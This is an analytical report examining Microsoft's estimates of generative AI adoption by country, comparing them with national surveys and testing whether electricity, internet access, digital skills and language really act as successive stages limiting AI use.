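| Greece | 44% | 19.1% |
| Spain | 38% | 41.8% |
| Germany | 32% | 28.6% |
| Poland | 23% | 28.5% |
| Italy | 20% | 27.8% |
| Romania | 18% | 16.2% |

The two sources give similar estimates for Spain, Germany and Romania, but very different ones for the other countries. Eurostat estimates that the share of people using generative AI is more than twice as high in Denmark as in Poland or Italy, while Microsoft estimates that it is almost the same in all three.

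Denmark, Germany and Poland had almost the same AI User Share in the first half of 2025, between 26.4% and 26.6%. All three then rose by 2.1 points in the second half of the year and by 2.5 points in the first quarter of 2026. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because their survey results are so different. Blending with the world average could produce this pattern if that average made up most of each estimate. Microsoft has not published the opt-in rates, so this explanation remains a guess.

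The difference also affects how to read the income trend. Misra and colleagues noted that Denmark uses less AI than expected for a country of its high income, and suggested public sentiment, education or regulation as possible reasons. But Denmark has the highest use in the European Union in Eurostat's data, so this shortfall may not exist. Spain's lead is partly confirmed, since it is above the European average in both sources, though it ranks sixth in the world only in Microsoft's.

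Surveys can also be inaccurate, because people forget and some do not realise that a feature they use is AI. The wording of the question matters too. Europa Press' *España es uno de los países europeos más entusiastas con la IA* (2026) reported in June that 60% of Spaniards use AI in their daily lives, far more than either Eurostat or Microsoft found. A question about "AI" may include voice assistants, translation and photo tools, which neither Eurostat nor Microsoft counts.

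In the United States, the Pew Research Center asks a nationally representative sample of adults whether they have ever used ChatGPT. The share who said yes rose from 23% in February 2024 to 34% in early 2025, when Microsoft put American AI use at 26.3%. The two figures are compatible because Pew's includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023, whom Microsoft does not count. Pew's data also support Microsoft's choice of age group, as only 6% of Americans aged 65 or over had tried ChatGPT by 2024.

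### Surveys that find more use in poorer countries

In some widely quoted surveys, people in emerging economies use AI more than people in rich ones. Most of these surveys recruit respondents online, which is enough to reverse the income gradient.

Suppose 30% of people in a poor country are online and half of those use AI, while in a rich country 95% are online and 35% of those use AI. An online survey will report 50% for the poor country and 35% for the rich one. Among the whole population, the shares are 15% and 33%. In the poor country the survey reaches only the minority who are online, who tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the rest. Paid survey panels exaggerate this skew, because their members are online often.

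Kenya is the clearest example of how much estimates can differ. In 2025 the market research firm GWI found that 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country it surveyed. Microsoft estimated that about 8% of working-age Kenyans used generative AI. If 35% of Kenyans are online and GWI's respondents are typical of them, about 15% of the population uses ChatGPT, a third of GWI's figure but nearly twice Microsoft's. GWI's respondents probably use AI more than other Kenyans who are online, so the true share may well be closer to Microsoft's estimate.

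The estimate for a single country depends on who is surveyed. In Brazil, a survey by Ipsos and Google put generative AI use above the global average, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil se destaca no uso de inteligência artificial, aponta pesquisa* (2026). Ipsos normally cautions that its online samples in Brazil are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Its global average covers only the countries it surveyed.

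The Brazilian research centre Cetic.br uses a nationally representative sample of households instead. Its 2025 survey found that 32% of internet users aged 10 and over, or about 50 million people, had used generative AI. *Brasil tem 168,7 milhões de usuários de internet* (Neri, 2026) reports that 168.7 million Brazilians in that age group, or 90.5%, are online. The whole age group is therefore about 186 million people, of whom roughly 27% have used generative AI. That is well above Microsoft's estimate of 17.1% for the second half of 2025. Because the survey includes people who are offline or poor, its sample is unlikely to explain the higher figure, which is another sign that Microsoft's estimates are too low for middle-income countries.

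The same survey shows that generative AI use within Brazil rises steeply with income. Among internet users, 69% of the richest social class had used generative AI, compared with 16% of the poorest two classes. All of these people are online, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the difference. Neri's report also lists equipment, costs and training as obstacles for Brazilians who already have access.

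Surveys that cover only AI users are even less suited to comparing countries. *Brasil supera EUA, Japão e Índia no uso avançado de inteligência artificial* (Neves, 2026) reports a Microsoft survey in ten countries, which found that 27% of Brazilian users give AI complex tasks, compared with 16% on average. This put Brazil ahead of the United States, Japan and India in depth of use. Where fewer people have adopted AI, those who have are likely to be the keenest, so a country can have a high figure among users but a low share of users.

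### What is known about low-income countries

Official statistics on AI use are rare outside rich and middle-income countries. Misra and colleagues note that surveys comparable to Pew's are scarce beyond the United States. They also quote a 2024 study of AI in low-income countries by Khan, Umer and Faruqe, which found no national data on AI adoption suitable for quantitative analysis.

The nearest substitute is a 2025 Pew survey that asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI. Its samples were designed to represent each country, including people who are offline. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Awareness therefore rises steeply with income, as we would expect if the online surveys overstate AI use in poorer countries. But awareness is a poor guide to use among rich countries.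 People in Japan are among the most aware, yet by Microsoft's figures they use AI only half as much as people in Spain.

None of Pew's 25 countries is low-income, which leaves two estimates for low-income countries. The World Bank estimates that under half a percent of their working-age people used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's estimate is more than ten times higher, and for most of these countries it is a regional average. Interviewing people in a random sample of homes in a few of these countries, as Cetic.br does in Brazil, could show which estimate is more accurate.

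## Whether each stage is needed for the next

The funnel assumes that each stage requires the one before, so the people at each stage are a subset of those at the previous stage. This assumption fits most people who use AI today, but it fits less well in the poorest countries, where Microsoft relies on it to explain why so few people use AI.

### Prerequisites, aids and things that rise together

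A stage is a prerequisite if nobody can reach the next one without it, so a single genuine exception shows that it isn't a prerequisite. An aid only makes the next stage easier to reach, so exceptions don't count against it. To test for an aid, researchers must compare people who are alike in other ways or run an experiment, such as the one with electricity connections in rural Kenya.

Two things can also rise together without either affecting the other. Piped water and AI use are both more common in rich countries than in poor ones, but people don't need piped water to use a chatbot. Piped water would have looked like another stage of the funnel if Microsoft's chart had included it.

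Some prerequisites apply to the system and not to each user. A chatbot needs power at the data centre and the mobile mast, but it can work for someone whose house has no electricity. Other requirements can be met in more than one way. A user must be able to take in the chatbot's answer, but can either read it or listen to it, so neither reading nor listening is a prerequisite on its own.

### What national shares can show about nesting

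In the Global South, 48.2% of people have digital skills and 15.4% of working-age people use AI. Ignoring the difference in age groups, every AI user could have digital skills, because the share with digital skills is larger. But the two shares add up to only 63.6%, so Microsoft's table is also consistent with no AI user having digital skills. It would be absurd if none did, but only data on individuals can rule it out.

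National shares can sometimes show that one stage isn't needed for the next, though, because if it were, the later stage couldn't have the larger share. Misra and colleagues list AI use both as a share of everyone and as a share of the connected population, and dividing the first by the second gives the internet figure they used. For Malawi, that figure is 19.5%, but only 16% of Malawians have electricity. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it is about 30%, compared with about 22% who have electricity. If these figures are right, at least a quarter of Congolese internet users have no electricity at home.

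The internet figures for such countries are rough. A small revision could erase Malawi's gap, although it would take a larger one to erase the Congolese gap. Household surveys could settle the question by asking the same people about electricity, internet use, skills and AI. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries run, already record whether a household has electricity and whether the person interviewed uses the internet.

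### Going online without electricity at home

People can use a mobile phone without electricity at home, although home electricity is the most convenient way to charge one. They charge their phones at a kiosk, at work, at a neighbour's house or from a small solar panel. Mobile masts in places without a grid run on diesel generators or solar power.

Electricity at home is also by far the cheapest way to charge a phone. If a kiosk charges 10 US cents to fill a 15-watt-hour battery, the customer pays nearly $7 per kilowatt-hour, dozens of times a typical grid price. People who have to walk to a kiosk and pay that much will probably use their phones sparingly. Electricity at home therefore helps people go online, probably a lot, and is closer to a prerequisite for using a desktop computer or a home router.

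### AI by telephone

Viamo, a Canadian social enterprise, runs telephone information services in Africa and Asia. Callers to its AI service, Ask Viamo Anything, need neither the internet nor a smartphone. According to Okeke (2025), in *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*, callers dial a local number and speak. Software turns the speech into text, a generative AI model produces an answer using material prepared for the country, and the caller hears it read aloud. The service is "offline" only for the caller, since the model still runs on distant computers.

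*Voice-First Generative AI for Impact*, a GSMA case study (Deshpande, 2025), describes the best-documented trial, which took place in Zambia. Customers of the operator MTN could already dial 667 to hear recorded messages about news, health or farming, with ten free calls a month. In May 2023, Viamo let some of these callers ask OpenAI's ChatGPT questions. Over 20 weeks, they made an average of 25 calls each, up from 5 in a similar period before, and listened to 40 messages, up from 9. Viamo had chosen people who already used the line often, and there was no comparison group, so the increase is weak evidence of how other Zambians would respond. The trial does show that people can use a language model regularly without going online.

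In 2024 the whole 667 service had 50,000 to 70,000 callers a month in Zambia, a country of about 21 million people. Even if all of them had used the AI, that would be at most about one Zambian in 300 a month. Viamo opened the AI service to every caller only in November 2024.

Viamo has since taken the idea elsewhere. Reuters' *No smartphone or internet?* (2024) describes a visually impaired man in Lagos who had struggled to find information without a smartphone and now gets it by phone call. According to GSMA's *Viamo Pakistan*, the company received a grant to build a service in Pakistan that answers questions in Urdu about floods and other disasters.

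Microsoft's statistics do not include these callers, because AI User Share starts from activity on Windows computers. This method makes AI users a subset of internet users in Microsoft's data. Even if telephone services grew to millions of regular users, the AI row of the funnel would not change.

### People who cannot read, and people who ask through others

Someone who cannot read can ask a phone assistant a question aloud and listen to the reply, and Viamo's line does not require an app.

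But removing one requirement can expose another. The Zambian service worked only in English, the official language but the first language of only about 2% of Zambians. Many more speak it as a second language, mostly learned at school, where they also learned to read. The pilot therefore probably missed many of the people who would have gained most from a spoken service. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* now advertises conversations "in your own language", but speech recognition is weakest in the languages with the least recorded speech.

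Other people use AI through someone else. A farmer may ask a nephew to put a question to ChatGPT, or an adviser may consult a chatbot before visiting the farm. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes an organised version, in which PATH, a global health organisation, and Viamo are giving community health workers in the states of Kano and Oyo a toll-free number for spoken medical guidance from an AI model. A patient with no phone, schooling or electricity may still get better treatment as a result.

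Whether the patient "uses" AI depends partly on the definition. AI User Share would exclude both the patient and the health worker, and a household survey would probably count only the health worker. This matters for policy because one connected adviser can serve hundreds of people, all of whom the funnel counts as losses. But the patient cannot ask follow-up questions alone and depends on someone else to judge whether the answer is sound.

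### Using AI without knowing it

Some people use AI without choosing to, for example when a search engine puts a generated summary above its results or a messaging app drafts a reply. Even skilled users often don't notice. In a 2024 Gallup and Telescope survey, nearly all American adults had used at least one common product with AI features in the past week, but almost two-thirds did not realise they had used AI. Most of those products, such as navigation and streaming apps, rely on older kinds of AI, so the result is better evidence of unreliable self-reports than of how many people use generative AI.

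People can use AI built into other products without finding a chatbot or having heard of one, which weakens the link between digital skills and AI use. They still need the internet, because these features reach them through apps and websites. As more companies add generative AI to products people already have, the number of users should move closer to the number of people online, at least if glancing at a generated summary counts as use.

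### Skills before the internet

Digital skills come after internet use in the funnel, but a lack of skills is also one of the main reasons people with network coverage stay offline.

Suppose 100 people in a town all have a signal and can afford a phone, but 40 of them stay offline because they cannot read or operate one. The other 60 go online and all pass the ITU's test of basic skills. The funnel would show 60 people at both the internet stage and the skills stage. The whole loss would appear before the internet stage and look like a problem of access, although a lack of skills caused it.

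There are also reasons to put internet access before digital skills, as Microsoft does. Nearly all internet users in both poor and rich countries have basic communication skills, which suggests that people learn these quickly once they are online. Someone who tells an interviewer that a phone is too hard to use may never have been able to afford one to practise on.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish two kinds of skills. People need to know how to switch on a phone, open an app and recognise a few words or symbols before they can go online by themselves. They learn to search, compare sources and spot a fraud mostly by being online. Microsoft's measure covers only the second kind, so the funnel has no stage for the first.

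### Language

A person can have electricity, an internet connection and digital skills and still get little from a chatbot that handles their language badly. Language models learn from text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little of it online.

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a country's language affects AI use. They grouped languages as high-, mid- or low-resource by how much training text exists, and classified each country by its dominant language. In 2025, AI User Share averaged 9.9% in low-resource-language countries and 21.3% in other countries.

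These countries are also poorer and less connected. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled them in GDP per capita, electricity, internet use and age structure. This reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so these factors account for about four-fifths of it. The remaining gap is about a fifth of the low-resource countries' average. The researchers concluded that language is an independent barrier to AI use.

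The evidence for that conclusion is thinner than it sounds:

- The 95% confidence interval for the relative shortfall runs from 4% to 38%. The researchers also tried three other methods, and two of these gave intervals that just include zero.
- After weighting, the comparison countries carried only as much information as about 21 equally weighted ones.
- The researchers did not adjust for schooling or literacy, which may be lower in the same countries.
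- The labels are uneven. Côte d'Ivoire counts as a low-resource-language country and Benin as a high-resource one, though French is the official language of both.
- Benin and Burkina Faso have different labels but the same AI User Share, 8.71%, because Microsoft gives both the West African average.

Using one regional estimate for several countries probably hides part of any real effect, since those countries cannot differ in the data. It also makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because the calculation counts the estimate as several separate observations. A modest effect of language is plausible, but the 20% is a rough guess at its size.

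### South Korea and Japan

If language keeps people from using AI, use should rise when models improve in a country's language. Microsoft argued that this happened in South Korea. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Microsoft also named government policy and the craze for Ghibli-style pictures as causes.

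Microsoft made a similar case for Japan. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese and GPT-4o about 80%, which narrowed the gap with English from 20 points to 9. Microsoft reported that GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version of the test.

English-speaking countries are a rough comparison, since generative AI's improved Korean and Japanese did not help most of their users. The table uses figures for the second quarter of 2026 from a Korean press report, 조 (2026), *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, and from IT之家.

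| Economy | AI User Share, first half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% | 14.7 | 57% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 24.7% | 8.0 | 48% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 49.9% | 8.2 | 20% |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 | 25% |

South Korea gained far more than either English-speaking country and now ranks 12th in the world in AI adoption (Nam 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). Japan gained about as many points as Ireland, but its relative rise was more than twice as large.

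The timing only partly fits the idea that models' better Korean and Japanese caused the gains. Microsoft linked the Korean surge to GPT-4o reaching all users, which it dated to April 2025. But people with free accounts had had limited access to GPT-4o since May 2024. The new addition in spring 2025 was the image feature, which takes hardly any Korean to use. In Japan the largest gain, 3.4 points, came in the first quarter of 2026, long after the biggest improvement in Japanese. Word of a better product may take a year or more to spread, so the delay doesn't rule out language as a cause. But policy, fashion and better models in general could also explain the gains.

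Misra, Zamir and colleagues class Korean as a mid-resource language and Japanese as a high-resource one. Spanish is also high-resource, yet AI use in Spain is almost twice that in Japan. Microsoft called the Korean case an encouraging signal for countries whose languages are scarce in training data, and expects AI use in those countries to rise as models improve. But most of them are also poorer and have fewer phones, so a better model would reach fewer people there.

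### Other conditions the chain leaves out

Chatbots must also be available in the user's country. American companies do not offer theirs everywhere, so someone in Cuba with a computer, an internet connection and every skill on the ITU's list may still be unable to open ChatGPT. Microsoft found that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, had 49% of the market in Cuba, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft attributed DeepSeek's popularity in Africa partly to price, because it requires no subscription or credit card.

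People also need to trust AI enough to try it, and to have a use for it. In a survey that Microsoft cites, about 67% of people in the United Arab Emirates trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. That may help explain why AI use is so much higher in the Emirates, although people may also come to trust AI by using it.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists four foundations that countries need for AI, a broader set than the stages in the funnel.

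| Foundation | What it covers | Nearest stage in the funnel |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | networks that bring people and firms online | internet, and the electricity that networks need |
| Compute | chips, data centres and cloud services | none |
| Context | data in local languages and about local conditions | none |
| Competency | the skills to use and adapt AI | digital skills |

The four foundations have no set order, and they describe countries rather than people. A country can therefore work on all four at once, and weakness in one need not stop progress in another. Zambians can use a model that runs abroad, so a country does not need its own data centres before its people can use AI. Context matters sooner than data centres do, because a model without local data may give a farmer advice suited to another climate.

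The bank's blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds electricity, management and institutions to the constraints. It recommends that developing countries adapt "small AI", meaning cheap models built for a single task, to local languages and needs. The funnel chart in Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 had no language stage. Its report for the second quarter lists local-language support, along with infrastructure and digital skills, as factors that decide how AI spreads, according to 조.

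### Leapfrogging and its limits

Economists use "leapfrogging" to mean adopting a newer technology without first adopting the one it replaced. Mobile phones are the standard example. Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two landlines per 100 people, but it now has more than 80 mobile subscriptions per 100. In rich countries, nearly every household had a landline before anyone had a mobile phone. In 1995, landline and mobile use both rose with income, and mobiles were much rarer, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that people needed a landline before they could get a mobile.

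Banking followed the same path in Kenya. M-Pesa, launched in 2007, lets people send and store money by phone without a bank account. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in a 2016 paper that it had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. But in place of bank branches, M-Pesa needed a new network of tens of thousands of shopkeepers who exchanged cash for phone credit and back.

People can skip a technology when another one does the same job. A radio signal carries a voice as well as a copper wire does, so a phone call does not need the wire. The economist W. Edward Steinmueller argued in 2001 that countries that skip a technology still need equipment, know-how and complementary skills, which the newer technology does not supply by itself.

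In a 2016 study, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram surveyed rural Kenyan households with and without grid connections and concluded that home solar is not a substitute for grid power because it cannot run many of the appliances people want. A solar panel provides enough electricity to ask a chatbot a question, but not to run an office.

People already skip stages to use AI. Most people in poor countries who try a chatbot do so on a phone and never own a computer, and Viamo's callers also do without a smartphone or a mobile data plan. Each skipped stage limits what the user can do. A caller can hear an answer of a few sentences but cannot check a source, edit a document or look at a chart.

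### Which links hold

| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A charged device and a signal → asking an AI service directly | strict | every route, including a phone call, needs both |
| Electricity at home → internet use | loose | people charge phones elsewhere, but at a higher price and with more effort |
| Internet use → AI use | loose | telephone services and helpers get round it, though so far for few people |
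| Internet use → digital skills | strict only by definition | the ITU usually asks only internet users, while a lack of simpler skills keeps people offline |
| Digital skills → AI use | fails as a prerequisite | people can speak to an assistant, or use AI built into an app |
| A language the model handles → AI use | close to strict | a second language will do, and the number of usable languages is growing |

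The first row is limited to "direct" use because the Nigerian patient needs no device. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop doesn't need a signal after downloading it, but few people do this.

People who skip an earlier stage, such as getting electricity or going online, can add few AI users in Japan, Spain, Brazil and Jordan, where nearly everyone has electricity and most people are online. They could add many in Kenya, where about a quarter of people have no electricity and a majority were offline in 2023. Whether they do depends on services that Microsoft does not count.

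## Drop-off between stages and where richer and poorer countries part

The fourth premise of Microsoft's argument is that the drop-off at each stage shows what holds people back. The largest drop-off is between having digital skills and using AI. In both the Global North and the Global South, most people with digital skills do not use AI. But the two groups differ most at an earlier stage, in the share of people with electricity who go online.

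### Conversion rates in the North and the South

The table shows the conversion rate at each step, which is adoption at one stage divided by adoption at the stage before. The starting point is the whole population, and the figures are Microsoft's for the first quarter of 2026.

| Step | North | South | North ÷ South | Share of the gap in AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population → electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 | 17.0% |
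| Electricity → internet | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 | 37.5% |
| Internet → digital skills | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 | 10.1% |
| Digital skills → AI use | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 | 35.4% |
| All four steps | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 | 100% |

Of every 100 people in the North, 2 have no electricity, 8 have electricity but are not online, 20 are online without digital skills, and 43 have the skills but do not use AI. The corresponding figures for the South are 11, 23, 18 and 33. In both groups, the largest drop-off is between having digital skills and using AI. If the largest drop-off showed the main obstacle, that obstacle would be the same in both groups, and it would be something other than a lack of electricity, internet access or digital skills.

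Comparing the two groups at each step is more informative. Multiplying a group's four conversion rates gives its AI use, because every stage's figure cancels except the last. Similarly, the North's advantage in AI use, a ratio of 1.79, is the product of the four ratios in the table (before rounding).

Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each step can be given a share of the gap. The natural logarithm of 1.24 is about 0.217 and that of 1.79 is about 0.580, so the step from electricity to the internet accounts for 0.217/0.580, or about 37%, of the gap. Electricity accounts for about 17%, digital skills for 10% and the last step for 35%. The skills share is small because internet users in the two groups have basic information skills at similar rates.

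### Two counterfactuals

By the same figures, the South would gain more AI users by matching the North at the first three steps than by matching it at the last. If it matched the North only at the last step, 39.2% of the 48.2% of Southerners who have digital skills would use AI, or 18.9% of all Southerners. If it matched the North only at the first three steps, 70.1% would have digital skills and 32.0% of them would use AI, or 22.4% of all Southerners.

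Improving only the last step would add 3.5 percentage points, and improving only the first three would add 7.0. The remaining 1.6 points of the 12.1-point gap would close only if all four steps improved, because a better last step adds more when more people reach it.

Neither change would fully close the gap between the South and the North. Matching the North on electricity, internet use and skills would close 58% of it, assuming that people who newly reached the third stage took up AI as readily as those already there.

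Microsoft attributed the widening gap to the South's limited electricity, connectivity and skills, but it has only one figure for each of those stages, so the figures also cannot explain a change over time. The North's AI use was 1.75 times the South's in the first half of 2025 and 1.78 times in the second quarter of 2026, when IT之家 put the two shares at 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points mostly because both shares rose at similar rates, which adds more points to the larger share.

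### How far to trust the sums

The data for the four stages cover different populations and years. The population figures are for 2024, and the internet figures are the ITU's 2024 estimates. The skills data come from surveys in various years, and the AI figures are for early 2026. The electricity and internet figures are shares of the whole population, whereas the AI figures are shares of people aged 15 to 64.

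The difference in age groups distorts the level of the last conversion rate much more than the comparison between North and South. About 65% of people in both regions are of working age. If nobody outside that age range used AI, about 18% of the whole population in the North and 10% in the South would use it. The last conversion rates would then fall from 39% and 32% to about 25% and 21%, but the ratio between them would hardly change.

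Errors in the internet figures affect the results more. The ITU revises its estimates every year, sometimes by more than ten percentage points for a whole region. If 70% of people in the South were online instead of 65.7%, and the same proportion of internet users had digital skills, the internet step would account for 27% of the gap and the last step for 46%, which reverses their order. The ranking is therefore a weak basis for deciding where to spend money.

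A coarser split is more reliable because it leaves out the skills stage, the least well measured of the four. It divides the gap into two parts, the share of people who are online and the share of those people who use AI. In the North 90.1% of people are online, compared with 65.7% in the South, and this accounts for 54% of the gap. The other 46% comes from AI use among people online, which is about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. If 70% of the South were online, the first part would account for 44% of the gap and the second for 56%. On Microsoft's data, roughly half of the gap arises before people go online and half afterwards.

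An error in the AI figures would affect only the second half, and China could make that error large. Microsoft's averages for the North, the South and the world imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, or roughly 1.1 billion. China has nearly one billion, too many to fit in that total alongside the United States, Europe and Japan, so Microsoft must count China in the South.

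China's official internet survey counted more than three times as many AI users in June 2025 as Microsoft's share for that half-year implies. Using the official count would raise the South's AI use by roughly seven to nine points, compared with a gap of 9.8 points at the time. People with digital skills would then be more likely to use AI in the South than in the North, so the whole gap would come from the earlier stages. Surveys also find more AI use than Microsoft does in some rich countries, such as Denmark, so a gap probably remains, but the 35% for the last step could be far too high.

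### AI use among people who are online

Misra and colleagues calculated AI use among people who are online by dividing AI User Share by the share of the population online. Among the 111 economies with their own AI estimate, this rate averaged 23% in the 15 with the lowest internet use and 20% in the rest. They concluded that the main barrier in those 15 is access rather than a lack of demand.

Microsoft repeated this interpretation for a general audience in its blog post *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), which noted that adoption is fastest where connectivity and digital infrastructure are strongest.

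However, the country table at the end of the 2025 paper does not reproduce these averages. Dividing its AI column by its connected column gives each economy's rate of internet use. AI use among connected people averages about 21% in the 15 economies with the lowest internet use and about 23% in the others, so the order is reversed. The medians are almost the same, at 21.6% and 21.4%.

Misra and colleagues may have written the text using an earlier version of their data. For example, they state that more than one in four connected people in Guatemala use AI, but their table gives 23.8%. Either way, the evidence supports the weaker claim that people online in the least connected economies use AI about as much as people online elsewhere.

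"Elsewhere" also combines two very different groups. The table below separates economies with a GDP per capita above $30,000 from the rest. It weights every economy equally and leaves out Haiti and Syria, which have no connected figure.

| Group, first half of 2025 | Number of economies | AI User Share | AI use among the connected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita above $30,000 | 29 | 33% | 34% |
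| Other economies | 65 | 16% | 19% |
| Lowest internet use | 15 | 9% | 21% |

People online in the 15 least connected economies use AI slightly more than those in the middle group and much less than those in the rich group. If everyone in the 15 came online and used AI at the same rate as those already online, AI use would rise from 9% to 21%, still well below the 33% in rich economies. Lack of internet access therefore explains much of the low AI use in the poorest countries, but much less of the gap between middle-income and rich ones.

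Thailand is a clear example from the middle group. In the 2025 data, about 91% of Thais were online, compared with 34% of Zambians, yet AI User Share was 9.1% in Thailand and 11.7% in Zambia. RYT9 put the Thai share at 13.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Internet use in Thailand was already too high to have grown by a similar proportion, so nearly all of the increase came from a larger share of internet users using AI.

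### Why dividing by internet use flatters poorly connected countries

The connected figure is a ratio with internet use as its denominator, so underestimating internet use raises it, as probably happened with Pakistan. A country whose internet use is underestimated is also more likely to be among the 15 least connected, so such errors tend to inflate that group's average.

Age has a similar effect, because the internet share includes children and the AI share does not. This can matter in Kenya, where more than a third of people are under 15. On the paper's figures, 36% of Kenyans are online and 7.8% of those of working age use AI, which implies that 22% of those online use AI. If children made up 40% of the population and were half as likely to be online as everyone else, 45% of older people would be online and 17% of them would use AI. The same adjustment would change little in Spain or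 Japan, where children are a small part of the population and nearly everyone is online.

The distortion is largest in countries whose AI figure is a regional estimate. For Burundi, Misra and colleagues divided the East African average of 6.37% by the country's own internet use, which their table implies was about 12%, and got 55%. The same calculation gave 66% for Uganda, which, if taken at face value, would be the highest in the world, ahead of Singapore at 61%.

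| Economy | AI User Share (regional average) | Internet use implied by the table | AI use among the connected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 6.37% | 28% | 23% |
| Eritrea | 6.37% | 20% | 32% |
| Burundi | 6.37% | 12% | 55% |
| Uganda | 6.37% | 10% | 66% |

All four countries have the same AI figure, so the share of internet users who use AI differs between them only because their internet figures differ. The lower a country's internet use, the higher this share appears. If 8.6% of people in Burundi use the internet, as World Bank data indicate, the share there would be 74%.

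The researchers left such cases out of their averages, but the table still includes them, without a warning about this column. The remaining economies have a milder version of the problem, because the method's minimum device factor inflates AI estimates where computers are scarce. Dividing an inflated estimate by a low internet figure exaggerates it further.

### Are the people online typical of those offline?

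Even perfect data on AI use among people online would not show whether people now offline would use AI if they got online. Internet users in poor countries tend to be richer, younger and better educated than people who are not yet online, and all three traits make someone more likely to use AI.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 adults in a country are online and 9 of those 30 use AI, a rate of 30%. If another 30 came online and used AI at the same rate, the number of AI users would double to 18. If the newcomers used AI at half that rate, there would be 13 or 14 users, and the rate among everyone online would fall to about 22%. It would fall even if the first 30 people used AI as much as before, because the original rate covered only the people who had found it easiest to get online.

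Selection also affects comparisons with rich countries. When only a third of a population is online, as in Zambia, the people online are mostly better-off and more urban. In Spain, nearly everyone is online, including pensioners and people who left school early. A fair comparison would set Zambia's internet users against the most advantaged third of Spaniards, who almost certainly use AI more than Spaniards as a whole. Comparing rates among people online therefore probably understates the gap in AI use between people in poor countries and similarly placed people in rich ones.

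Misra and colleagues concede part of this objection when they caution that newcomers may have weaker skills or poorer connections. They do not discuss income, age or schooling, which their data cannot measure because the data cover devices, not the people using them.

In Brazil's household survey, internet users in the richest social class were more than four times as likely to have used generative AI as those in the two poorest classes. A rate of use measured among internet users when mainly richer Brazilians were online would have greatly overestimated use among those who came online later.

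Estimates of AI use in Kenya show how much survey selection can matter. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reported that 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month. The article contrasted this with 8.7%, which matches Microsoft's estimate for Kenya in the first quarter of 2026. Dividing 8.7% by the 36% of Kenyans who are online gives 24%, so the different denominators explain only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the skewed samples typical of online surveys and a broad idea of what counts as an AI tool, although Microsoft's estimate may also be too low.

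Access still matters, but because of selection, new internet users would probably adopt AI at a lower rate than people already online. How much lower is unknown, because measuring it would take surveys that follow people as they first come online.

### The six economies, stage by stage

The table gives figures for the six example economies. Internet use is the rate implied by the paper's country table, to match the figures above for connected people. It is within about one percentage point of the ITU figure for every economy except India, where the older ITU figure was 56%. AI use is for the first quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with figures for all six.

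| Economy | Electricity | Internet | Digital skills | AI User Share | AI use ÷ internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 77% | 36% | no comparable figure | 8.7% | 24% |
| India | 99.5% | 71% | no comparable figure | 17.6% | 25% |
| Jordan | over 99% | 93% | no comparable figure | 29.7% | 32% |
| Brazil | over 99% | 85% | no comparable figure | 19.1% | 22% |
| Spain | 100% (assumed) | 96% | no comparable figure | 44.2% | 46% |
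| Japan | 100% (assumed) | 88% | no comparable figure | 22.5% | 26% |

The last column shows AI users as a share of internet users, leaving out digital skills because there is no comparable figure for them. In four of the six economies, this share is between 22% and 26%. On these figures, a Japanese internet user is hardly more likely to use AI than a Kenyan one, although Japan's GDP per capita is 17 times Kenya's.

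Japan's AI use is 2.6 times Kenya's, and the difference in internet use accounts for about 93% of that gap on the logarithmic measure. Adjusting for Kenya's children, as above, would lower its figure in the last column to about 19%, and internet use would then account for less of the gap. Even so, the comparison between Kenya and Japan fits the funnel best. Far more people drop out before going online in Kenya than in Japan, and the largest part of Kenya's drop-off is among people who already have electricity, fewer than half of whom use the internet.

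In India, 99.5% of people have access to electricity, but 29% are still offline. If everyone were online and used AI at the rate of India's current internet users, the country's AI User Share would be about 25%, higher than Japan's in the same quarter. If internet access stayed the same but Indians online used AI at the rate of internet users in the North, the share would be about 22%. The two changes would bring similar gains, but using the older figure of 56% of Indians online would make access look much more important.

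The funnel explains much less of the gap within the two pairs of countries that income fails to predict. Spain's AI use is almost twice Japan's, and internet use accounts for only about 14% of the difference. Jordan's is about one and a half times Brazil's, and internet use accounts for about 20%. In all four countries, nearly everyone has electricity and most people are online, so the countries differ mainly at the last step. Microsoft's figures show the size of the drop-off there but not its cause.

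## What the drop-off implies for the spread of AI

The last premise in Microsoft's argument is that getting more people to the earlier stages will raise AI use. The funnel suggests that AI use can grow a lot among people who already have digital skills, that it cannot rise above the share of people who have reached the earlier stages, and that people who get a connection will go on to use AI. All three predictions depend on how fast AI use is rising now.

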